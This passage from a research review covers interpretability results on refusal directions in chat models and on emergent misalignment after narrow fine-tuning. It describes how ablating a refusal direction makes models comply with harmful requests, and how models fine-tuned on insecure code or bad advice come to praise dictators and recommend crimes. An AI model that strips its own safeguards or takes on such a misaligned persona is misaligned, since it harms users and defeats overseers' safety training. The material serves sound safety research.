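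Theorems support this link, but *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (2026) notes that they assume idealised training on ever longer inputs. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) expresses doubt that a large network with random starting weights will easily find a short program just because one exists. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no general formula can give the length of training inputs needed to guarantee success on all longer ones. For a restricted class that matches fixed-precision transformers, a bound exists but grows exponentially. So even if we know that a simple rule exists, we may not know how much training or testing is enough.

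### Turning an explanation into a proof

If researchers understand a network, they should be able to prove something about it without trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on 151 small transformers that had learned to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has a single attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 50 gets about 40 times as much as 47.

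The researchers proved lower limits on the network's accuracy and measured each proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it. The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs, which takes about 2^47 operations and gives the true accuracy, 99.92% on average. A second proof uses the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters, and that the network must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones with at most three different numbers. This proof takes about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guarantees 95.3% accuracy.

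A third proof also uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, so it can group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case for them. It takes about 2^21 operations but guarantees only 70.2% accuracy. Without a refinement based on which parts of the network barely vary, the guarantee falls to 34.9%.

Understanding the networks therefore shortened the proofs, but the shorter proofs guaranteed less. Their guarantees were stronger on networks that fitted the explanation more closely. This makes a proof a useful test of faithfulness, because it must allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out. An ordinary ablation measures only the average effect of removing those parts.

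The main obstacle was small errors with no known pattern. Suppose a calculation contains 100 errors, each either 1 or −1. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 10 in either direction, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless it can show why the errors don't all have the same sign. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified several of the network's matrices separately. Their worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small.

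This gives Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument some support even in a tiny network, since a short explanation can describe the main mechanism well and still leave out information needed for a guarantee. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour. That might work for ordinary inputs, but an attacker looks for inputs on which the errors add up instead of cancelling out.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) extended the method to networks that combine permutations, and used the proofs to compare rival explanations. But people still have to write these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls the key bottleneck for larger models.

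### Several explanations of the same network

Most explanations have to pass weaker tests than a proof, and many explanations of the same network can pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counts them for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every test input when run alone. On average, each circuit had over 500 interpretations in terms of simple logical steps. For two candidate algorithms, they also found a total of 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network's neurons so that intervening on either had the same effect.

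As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that had to learn several tasks at once had fewer interpretations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. The researchers also trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

Some of this ambiguity comes from weak tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network in which two parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Each part alone reproduces the network's behaviour. But if researchers set A to 0 in the full network, B still produces the right answer, whereas an explanation containing only A predicts 0. Testing the parts one at a time leaves only the explanation that includes both.

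Researchers disagree about how much the choice of circuit matters in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different parts that carried out the same computation, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. If so, the choice would matter little. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits produced by different reasonable choices of method and found that they were not interchangeable. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternative circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident.

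Multiple explanations are harmless if they all make the same predictions, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* concedes that an explanation may only need to be useful. They become a problem when they agree on tested inputs but disagree on others, because a safety team that chose the wrong one would have no warning.

### A tiny network that nobody has explained

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has published a set of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand networks fully. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes three of these networks, which learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the list one number at a time and update a few neurons at each step.

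ARC asks researchers to work out a network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples. For a 10-parameter network that takes lists of two numbers, ARC deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. ARC more or less understands a 32-parameter network, but has not managed to deduce the accuracy of a 432-parameter network, which is right 95.3% of the time on lists of ten numbers.

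The researchers explained only 5 of this network's 16 neurons. One tracks the largest number up to the step before last, and others compare the latest number with the largest of various earlier ones. Most of the remaining 11 have many more connections. The researchers also used the idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, though it needs 22 neurons. So a clear method exists, but training produced something harder to follow, as in Wolfram's experiments.

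How hard these networks are to explain depends less on their size than on whether their weights follow a pattern that people can recognise. A list of 432 weights fits on a page, so the limits of human memory cannot fully account for the difficulty of explaining a network that small. The network that does modular addition, the kind used on a clock, has hundreds of times as many weights and is much easier to explain.

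ARC's standard is strict, however, because the estimate must be as accurate as testing the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. A person could know roughly how a network works and still not meet it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that beat random testing on very wide networks, but these had random weights and had learned nothing. AIcrowd, which runs a contest with ARC on the same problem, notes that the method breaks down in deeper networks and describes trained ones as "remarkably hard".

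### Tasks without an exact rule

Refusal and harmlessness differ from all these tasks because nobody can write down the right answer for every input. The results are still relevant to these behaviours because they show that ordinary training can produce a short algorithm, and that such an algorithm can explain correct behaviour on new inputs. But researchers chose the tasks because exact rules existed, so the results provide little evidence about how often training produces short algorithms elsewhere.

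The exact rules also made the explanations much easier to find and check. Mathematicians had studied waves and remainders for centuries before researchers looked for them in a transformer. We have no comparable theory of harm to guide a search for patterns. Gross and colleagues can prove a limit on a network's performance only if that performance is formally defined. A proof about refusal would need a substitute for "harmful", such as the labels people gave to a set of requests. It would guarantee agreement with those labels, including any mistakes, and would not cover other requests.

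Refusal may still be explainable even though the 432-parameter network has been difficult to explain. ARC wants to account for nearly every right and wrong answer that network gives, whereas a safety team might only need to know what makes a model stop refusing. Even without an exact rule, researchers can test an explanation by using it to predict what a network will do on new kinds of input, as they have done with networks that judge whether parentheses match.

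## Experiments on refusal in chat models

Refusal has no exact rule, but researchers can examine a chat model's activations while it processes a request, change them, and see whether the model still refuses. The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Andy Arditi and colleagues. Later work has repeated its main result and changed how researchers interpret it.

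### One direction and two tests

To find the direction, researchers run a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. They average the activations over each set and subtract:

r = average over harmful requests − average over harmless requests.

Suppose the average for harmful requests is (4, 5) and the average for harmless requests is (1, 1). Then r is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing it by 5 gives an arrow of length one, u = (0.6, 0.8). The reading along this arrow is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 for the average harmful request and 1.4 for the average harmless one.

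In the removal test, the researchers give the model harmful requests and ablate the direction, which turns each activation x into

x − (x · u) u.

If the model needs this direction in order to refuse, it should now comply. In the addition test, they give it harmless requests and steer with r, which turns x into

x + αr,

where α sets the strength. With α = 1, the average harmless request's reading rises from 1.4 to 6.4, the same as the average harmful request's. If the direction is enough to cause refusal, the model should now decline even to suggest a soup recipe.

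A real model has a different r at each layer and token position, so researchers compute many candidates and keep the one whose removal reduces refusal the most. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) also follows this procedure. The chosen candidate is bound to do well on the requests used to select it, so a fair test has to use other requests.

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Removing the refusal direction sharply reduced refusals of 100 harmful instructions in every model, and adding it made the models refuse 100 harmless instructions most of the time. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) reports an equally large effect in a newer model with 14 billion parameters, which complied with 4.9% of harmful English requests before the removal and 99.8% afterwards.

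Researchers usually count refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or by having another model classify the answers. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* checked both methods on 401 answers that human raters had classified unanimously. The phrase search agreed with the raters on 90% of the answers, and the classifier agreed with them on 96.3%. These errors are far too small to explain the effects of removal and addition.

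Arditi and colleagues warned that their result might not extend to larger or proprietary models, and that their method for choosing the direction used rules of thumb. They called it a "refusal direction" because of what it does, but acknowledged that it might represent something else, such as danger. Calculating r cannot determine what it represents, because r includes every average difference between the two sets of requests. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in their topics and vocabulary as well as in how the model responds to them.

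### Cones of directions

Some evidence suggests that r represents more than refusal. Removing it has little effect on most tests of general ability but lowers scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) report in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that the score of one 9-billion-parameter model fell from 61.1 to 52.8.

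They looked for a cleaner direction by starting with a random one and adjusting it in small steps. The adjustments were meant to make the model answer harmful requests when the direction was removed and refuse harmless ones when it was added, while ensuring that removing it left answers to harmless requests unchanged. With the resulting direction, the same model's TruthfulQA score fell only to 56.7. Across seven models, the drop in score was about 40% smaller on average than with r.

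Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They call such a region a cone, and it contains every direction of the form

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N,

where the b's are perpendicular arrows and none of the λ's is negative. If one arrow points north and another points east, for example, the cone contains every direction between north and east. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, and checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. The effect on refusal weakened as they added dimensions, especially in smaller models. One possible reason is that larger models have more room. The activations of their 14-billion-parameter model contain 5,120 numbers, compared with 1,536 in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

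Finding a cone does not prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose a model used only one direction, and it ran through the middle of a five-dimensional cone. Its overlap with each of the cone's five basis vectors would be 1/√5 (about 0.45), so removing one of them would lower the reading along the true direction by a fifth. That could be enough to make the model comply with a request that had only just triggered a refusal.

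Wollschläger and colleagues therefore tested whether different directions act independently. Perpendicular directions may not, because removing one leaves the activation's component along the other unchanged at that layer but changes the activation that later layers work with. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to r, and removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They proposed a stricter test called representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the activation and the other direction at any layer. They added this requirement to their search and still found several directions that controlled refusal. Each new direction tended to have a weaker effect than the previous ones, but all had far more effect than random directions. In a model with 2 billion parameters,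 removing more of these directions at once stopped more refusals, and removing four or more stopped more than removing r did. Removing several versions of r from different layers did not bring this improvement.

The results fit better with several directions adding up to cause a refusal than with each direction being able to cause one alone. If two directions contribute 3 each and the model refuses when the total exceeds 5, removing either one stops the refusal. The model would still refuse after losing one direction if the other were enough by itself.

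The evidence for separate mechanisms has limits, however. Wollschläger and colleagues trained all the directions towards the same example answers, so the directions may have more in common than the test suggests. They also measured independence only at the last token of each prompt. A search through thousands of dimensions might also find directions that a model rarely uses, although they showed that changing a prompt's text can lower the reading along one of their directions.

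### Recognising harm and refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) investigated what the refusal direction represents. In a chat model's input, the user's request is followed by a few tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. The researchers compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last of these marker tokens.

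Researchers first used requests that the models had handled correctly to locate two groups in the models' internal representations: refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones. Harmful requests that a model had wrongly accepted tended to lie closer to the harmful group at the end of the request, but closer to the harmless group at the end of the marker that follows it. Harmless requests that a model had wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply with it.

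Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, both measured at the end of the request. Adding this direction to harmless requests also produces refusals, so counting refusals can't distinguish it from the refusal direction. To tell the two apart, they added a question after each request asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". The models normally answered "No" for harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

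The change to "Certainly" is the stronger part of this evidence, because a push towards refusing would not by itself make a model say it. "No" is harder to interpret because it is both the correct reply for a harmless request and a word that models use to refuse. The refusal direction could therefore favour "No" even if it did affect the model's judgement of harm. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers agreed that the refusal direction may be shallow and mainly elicit words of refusal. They expected that without the instruction to reply "Certainly" or "No", a steered model would sometimes ignore the question and decline to answer.

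The harmfulness directions also varied more across types of risk than the refusal directions did. We would expect this if a model recognises fraud, poison and harassment in different ways but responds to all of them with much the same refusal.

The separation between the harmfulness and refusal signals helps explain some failures. For some disguised requests, the refusal signal is weak but the harmfulness signal stays strong. Further training that taught models to accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. Zhao and colleagues used this signal to detect harmful requests that the model had failed to refuse. In one model, it detected 75% of those disguised with persuasive arguments, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to flag unsafe text. The detector still missed a quarter of these requests, so models can also fail to recognise harmful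 requests. *HARC* (2026) proposes further training that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, and reports safer behaviour with no loss of general ability.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. A model may say that it cannot listen to a recording, or ask what an unfinished question means. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tested whether a single direction covers all these cases, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers, who work at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, sorted prompts from four public collections into 11 categories:

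- six concerned with safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice
- two concerned with the model's limits, namely requests for things it cannot do and requests that treat it as a person
- two concerned with missing information, namely incomplete questions and questions with no definite answer
- one made up of harmless requests that look harmful, which models sometimes refuse by mistake.

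They calculated a direction for each category. In the model Gemma 2 9B, two directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, but the similarity was 0.92 between the directions for hate speech and help with crimes, and 0.13 between those for general safety and incomplete questions. Chance differences between samples of prompts cannot explain the low similarities, because directions calculated from separate samples of the same category had an average similarity of at least 0.95.

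The Qatar team then added each direction to Gemma's activations on 200 prompts, half of which called for a refusal. At full strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts that called for it and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The paper describes these effects as nearly identical, but differences between directions are hard to see when all the refusal rates are close to 100%. At less than a third of that strength, the share of harmless prompts that Gemma refused ranged from 38% to 82%, depending on the direction.

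Much of this variation seems to come from how strongly each direction pushes the model toward refusal. At the lower strength, the direction for help with crimes led Gemma to refuse 98% of the prompts that called for refusal and 66% of the harmless ones. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person gave almost the same result, 100% and 66%, when the team doubled its strength. The direction for incomplete questions was the one clear exception to the general pattern, as it had almost no effect on how often Qwen 7B refused.

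The directions also changed how the models refused. When the team asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady, the direction for help with crimes made it answer that stealing is wrong. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it answer that, as an AI, it wasn't capable of stealing. In a larger sample, all of Gemma's refusals under that direction cited its own limits. In the other two models, the same direction most often produced refusals on safety grounds, so the directions affect the style of refusal less consistently across models than they affect whether a model refuses.

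Removing a direction gave less uniform results than adding one. The team removed a direction derived from safety requests and tested Gemma on prompts that it had previously refused. Gemma then refused at most 15% of the prompts in the safety categories, but 34% to 45% of those in the four categories about its limits or missing information. The other two models also refused around 30% to 50% in most of these four categories, though they refused 11% and 15% of incomplete questions. Their results are harder to interpret because the team had selected the prompts based on Gemma's refusals, not theirs.

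The effect of removing a direction also depends heavily on which prompts researchers use to calculate it. All 11 directions made Gemma refuse when the team added them, but for ten of them, removing the direction stopped fewer than 5% of Gemma's refusals across a mixed set of prompts. Two directions came from the same collection of safety prompts but used different selections of 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. Removing one stopped 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, and removing the other stopped 75.8%.

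Adding a direction strongly enough may cause refusals through a mechanism that the model seldom uses, so addition is weak evidence about what the model normally relies on. Removing a direction is a better test of that, and it shows that many of the directions that can cause refusal are not necessary for it.

The Qatar team also tried a direction built from all 11 categories. Averaged over five random selections of prompts, removing it stopped 46% of refusals in Gemma, 38% in Llama 3 8B and 35% in Qwen 7B. The paper's main text reports 70% to 87% for this mixed direction, but its detailed results give those figures for directions built from other selections of prompts. Even at the lower averages, removing the mixed direction stopped more refusals than removing most of the single-category directions, which suggests that the categories have something in common.

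The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find out what the refusal directions for different categories share. For each category, they ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on harmless prompts that the model answered. In each of three layers of Gemma, between 878 and 893 of the 16,384 features were in the top 1,000 for all 11 categories. Other features were more specialised, such as one for requests to write harassing messages and another for requests to transcribe audio. The team concludes that each refusal direction is a different mixture of a shared core and specialised features. Steering with ten of the highest-ranked features also made the models refuse, whereas steering with ten random features had a much weaker effect.

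The size of the core may be misleading, because 10 of the 11 categories used the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison. A feature that is rarely active on those prompts could rank highly in all 10 even if it had little to do with refusal. The meanings of the features are also uncertain. A language model labelled one feature as a sign of requests for harmful public messages based on one set of prompts, and as a sign of requests for unsupported media based on another.

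If the core is real, ten features are enough for simple control, but a full account of refusal would involve hundreds. That is only about 5% of the autoencoder's dictionary, but still far more than a person could keep in mind.

### Refusal in other languages

Refusal has also been tested across languages, because the same harmful request can produce quite different activations in each. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* covered 14 languages and found that removing a direction calculated from English requests stopped nearly all refusals in the others. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. The paper limited its claim to languages in which a model reliably refuses harmful requests.

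Ivanova added three languages with less available training text: Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Before any intervention, the model she tested already complied with 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. A direction can't stop many refusals if there are few to stop, so she measured the share of the remaining refusals that removal eliminated:

(compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before).

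For the English direction on Tajik requests, the score is (0.991 − 0.920) / (1 − 0.920), or about 0.89. The Belarusian direction also worked in most languages, though it scored only 0.13 on Bashkir. The Tajik direction scored 0 even on Tajik. Removing the Bashkir direction made the model refuse Bashkir requests more often, giving a score of −1.30.

The method is probably part of the explanation. The difference between averages can capture refusal only if the model refuses the harmful requests, but in Bashkir and Tajik it mostly answers both the harmful and the harmless ones. Ivanova did find signs of a signal resembling English refusal in both languages, but at different layers.

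To test whether the same control works in these languages, Ivanova added the English direction. This reduced compliance with harmful requests to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Ivanova tested a single model and used machine translations checked by people without native fluency in the three languages.

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) investigated where refusal fails by training probes to distinguish harmful from harmless requests in 18 languages, using the activations of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Given one harmful and one harmless request in a language such as Turkish or Hindi, a probe rated the harmful one as more harmful at least 85% of the time, even though the models often complied with harmful requests in these languages. In Yoruba and Zulu, which have even less training text, the probes did little better than chance in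 the later layers.

The model seems to fail in two ways. In some languages it represents the harm, but its activation along the refusal direction stays too low to trigger a refusal. In others it barely represents the harm. This account is somewhat uncertain because the model may not use the information that the probes detect. The probes might also have learned to recognise certain words, since each harmless request was a copy of a harmful one with the harmful phrase replaced.

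Ifebi and colleagues also calculated five-dimensional refusal cones from English requests. The first direction separated harmful from harmless requests across languages, except in those with the least training text. The other four helped little or not at all outside English. A model may therefore have several ways to refuse in English but only one shared across languages.

### From control to mechanism

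These experiments are good evidence that a simple intervention can control refusal in the models tested, which are open chat models and mostly small by current standards. Several groups have switched refusal off or on by changing a model's activations along one direction. The control is coarse, since a large change makes a model refuse almost everything, and one direction does not cover every kind of refusal or every language.

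Refusal can be simple to control even if the judgement behind it is complicated. Suppose a classifier with billions of weights gives a yes-or-no answer by calculating a weighted sum of its last hidden layer's activations. The weights in this sum define a direction, and removing that direction from the activations gives every input the same score, however complicated the earlier layers are. Finding a direction that controls a decision near the output therefore gives no information about how hard the decision was.

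The refusal direction is more informative than that, because it can take effect well before the last layer and across many topics. This suggests that a model's judgements about different harms feed into a shared signal. Most of the computation may still happen before that signal appears, because recognising harm takes far more knowledge than refusing does. Zhao and colleagues' findings are consistent with this, since harmfulness directions differ between types of risk while refusal directions vary less.

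Finding a direction that controls refusal does not show how many parts of the model produce the signal. Researchers need circuit traces to study that. The same caution applies to other behaviours that researchers can control with a direction, including broad misalignment.

Being able to control refusal through a single direction also does not show that a model will refuse harmful requests it wasn't tested on. In both tests the researchers set the reading along that direction themselves, whereas in ordinary use it depends on the request. Suppose a model refuses when the reading exceeds 5, and a harmful request produces a reading of 9 in English but only 3 in Hindi. Both tests would succeed, because removing the direction would stop the refusal in English and adding enough of it would cause a refusal in Hindi. But without intervention, the model would comply with the Hindi request.

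A shared signal could even make refusal more fragile, because anything that lowers it affects many kinds of request at once. Arditi and colleagues took their result as a sign that current safety training is brittle. These experiments therefore don't resolve Hendrycks and Hiscott's concern about unusual cases. The signal can accurately summarise how a model treats familiar requests and still be too low for an unfamiliar one that the model ought to refuse.

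## Experiments on misalignment that spreads from narrow training

Refusal is one decision about one request, so it is not very surprising that a single direction can control it. Misaligned behaviour across many topics looks harder to trace to a compact cause. Jan Betley and colleagues gave researchers a way to study it in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The set consisted of 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. Afterwards the model also praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

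In the usual test, another language model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which keeps gibberish out of the count. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Rates depend so heavily on the questions and the judge that the safest comparison is between a model and its own control.

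Betley's team also fine-tuned models on nearly the same code, but changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code as teaching material. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone cannot explain the effect, and the apparent intention behind it seems to matter. However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that the new requests had partly hidden the problem. GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version still gives misaligned answers when a question contains cues from that training, such as a statement that the task is for educational purposes.

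### Two accounts of the spread

Nadaf divides the explanations into two kinds. One, the inference account, treats the training examples as evidence about their author. Someone who writes competent code but leaves security holes in it without mentioning them is probably careless or malicious. If a model represents the kind of author it is imitating and uses that representation on every topic, fine-tuning that changes the representation can change the model's behaviour on all of them.

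According to the accumulation account, training changes the weights in whatever ways make insecure code more likely, and some of those changes happen to affect unrelated behaviour. This explanation does not require the model to represent an author of the code.

The accounts lead to different predictions. If the inference account is right, the link between the narrow lesson and the broad misbehaviour should exist before fine-tuning starts, and blocking the author representation should prevent the spread. Dividing a fixed amount of bad data among more topics should also make the misalignment worse, because someone who gives reckless advice about medicine, money and sport is more likely to be reckless in general.

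### Persona features in GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) uses "persona" to mean a type of person that a model can act like because it learned the pattern from its training text. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) searched for personas inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare its activations before and after. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most on a set of test questions, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

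The strongest of the ten features is active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Its activity also rose more in every misaligned model in the comparison than in any aligned one. Many of the other features related to sarcasm.

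Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during its original training. Wrong advice is more probable from a villain or a sarcastic character, so fine-tuning can fit the wrong advice by strengthening such a character, which strengthens its other habits too. This is close to the inference account. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead proposes that narrow training erodes a model's safety training. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

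These results are good evidence that simple mechanisms can control misaligned behaviour, but no single feature reproduced the pattern of misbehaviour of any fine-tuned model. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors.

Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, found that the feature weakened most is strongly active where an assistant's reply begins. Strengthening it again brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models without making their answers incoherent. But subtracting many of these assistant features from the original model did little to make it misaligned. Researchers can therefore restore good behaviour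 either by suppressing a bad persona or by restoring the usual one, and the success of one method does not show that it acts on the only cause.

### One direction or several

OpenAI's features came from one model. Soligo and colleagues asked in 2025 whether models fine-tuned on different bad data end up with the same internal change. According to Nadaf, they calculated a misalignment direction for each model from differences between average activations. The cosine similarity between these directions was above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one direction at every layer cut a model's misalignment from 17% to 0.25%, and removing the same direction from two models trained on other data reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

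All of these models started as copies of one model, and the researchers calculated the directions only after the models had become misaligned. They warned that the representation could be more complex even though a single direction worked.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the agreement between directions depends on the training data. In Olmo, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the directions from training on bad medical advice and risky financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, while removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

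Part of the difference comes from the format of the examples. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as programming tasks and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The programming versions caused about half as much misalignment as the advice versions. In another model, the direction from medical advice had a similarity of only 0.46 with the direction from the same advice written as code. A direction can therefore be a simple way to control models that learned from similar-looking data, but there is no sign of one direction for misalignment in general.

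### A subspace fixed before fine-tuning

A direction calculated from a misaligned model might result from the fine-tuning without causing misalignment to spread. Nadaf avoided this problem by looking for the relevant structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model with 14 billion parameters, before any fine-tuning on bad data.

Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Since the answers were identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf collected these differences for medicine, finance, sport and code, and kept the four main directions for each. Each set of four directions spans a subspace, as two arrows pointing different ways on a table span its surface.

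The four subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones would score about 0.0008. Nadaf combined them into a shared core of eight dimensions, out of the 5,120 in the model's activations. About 82% of this core lay outside a similar core for writing style, so it reflects more than the difference between formal and casual language.

Nadaf saved the subspace and then fine-tuned the model on bad advice. Without any intervention, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations throughout training, the model gave no misaligned answers across 83 groups of questions. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5%.

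In the opposite test, Nadaf added the subspace to the activations of the original model, which had not been trained on the bad advice. As the strength increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. At least 98% of the answers were coherent. A random vector of the same size caused no misalignment at any of these strengths.

This is the strongest evidence so far that something compact can cause broad misalignment, because the subspace existed before the behaviour and Nadaf tested it both ways. However, the random subspace used as a control may contain much less of the model's normal activity, so removing it may disturb the model less. Nadaf did not control for this difference.

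The intervention also removed the bad behaviour in the fine-tuned model's training subject, where the share of answers that followed the bad example fell from about 90% to zero. Nadaf therefore cannot tell whether the intervention removed something specific to misalignment or the model's ability to play a bad character at all. Both measurements come from the judge's alignment score, so they are not independent evidence.

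The timing of the removal also matters. When Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that had already been fine-tuned, only 36% of the misalignment disappeared. The subspace seems necessary for the behaviour to form under this kind of training, but most of the behaviour can persist without it afterwards, unless removal is just less effective at that stage.

The results supported the inference account's other predictions less well. Nadaf measured how the first training step changes the probability of misaligned answers. Insecure code raised it more than the teaching version did, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect they shared, and ordinary harmless chat raised it more than insecure code did. Dividing the same amount of bad data among four topics raised the probability of misaligned answers more than combining four separately trained models did, but the result was reversed on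 a measure that also counted changes in the probability of good answers.

Misalignment was weak in Nadaf's own models trained on code. Those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The contrast that Betley's team had found therefore did not appear. All of Nadaf's results come from this one model.

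### Changing activations and changing weights

Blocking the subspace in the weights did not have the same effect as blocking it in the activations, even though fine-tuning changes activations only by changing weights. Nadaf removed from every training update the part that would have made the weights write along the subspace. Misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% for the same training without the restriction.

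This can happen, for example, when a later layer that training does not change turns activity along a direction v into activity along u. If training is prevented from making earlier layers write along u, it can still make them write more along v, which the later layer then converts into activity along u. Blocking u in the activations prevents this because it blocks activity along u regardless of its source.

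Three attempts to edit the weights after training also failed. In one, Nadaf subtracted the part of the weight change that lay along the subspace, but this was only 0.3% of the total change, and misalignment did not fall. In another, Nadaf cleared the subspace from the weights that write to the activations, but steering brought the misalignment back as strongly as in the unedited model. When Nadaf searched the edited model for the subspace again, about 97% of it lay in the space that the edit was meant to clear.

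The edits all translated the subspace into weights in the same way. Nadaf has identified another set of weight directions in which fine-tuning makes far more of its changes, and nobody has tried editing those after training. A few dimensions of activation are enough to control the behaviour, but no one has yet found a similarly small part of the weights to remove.

How the weights are updated also affects how much misalignment spreads. Low-rank adaptation, a popular method that takes less compute, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, an addition of rank 32 has about 328,000 adjustable numbers, while the matrix itself has 26 million. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained a model with 32 billion parameters on insecure code. After low-rank adaptation,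 3.4% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after updating all the weights on the same data. The researchers think the persona is a shortcut for fitting the data, and that training relies on it less when there are more numbers to adjust. If so, the two accounts are partly compatible, since optimization would be using a persona that already exists.

Drake and Eberstadt also found that intervening on a persona direction can make misalignment worse. Removing a model's own persona direction cut misalignment from 21% to 10% in one case. But steering away from the direction while training on bad medical advice raised misalignment from about 19% to 28% in the large model and from about 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter model. Steering with random directions did not raise it.

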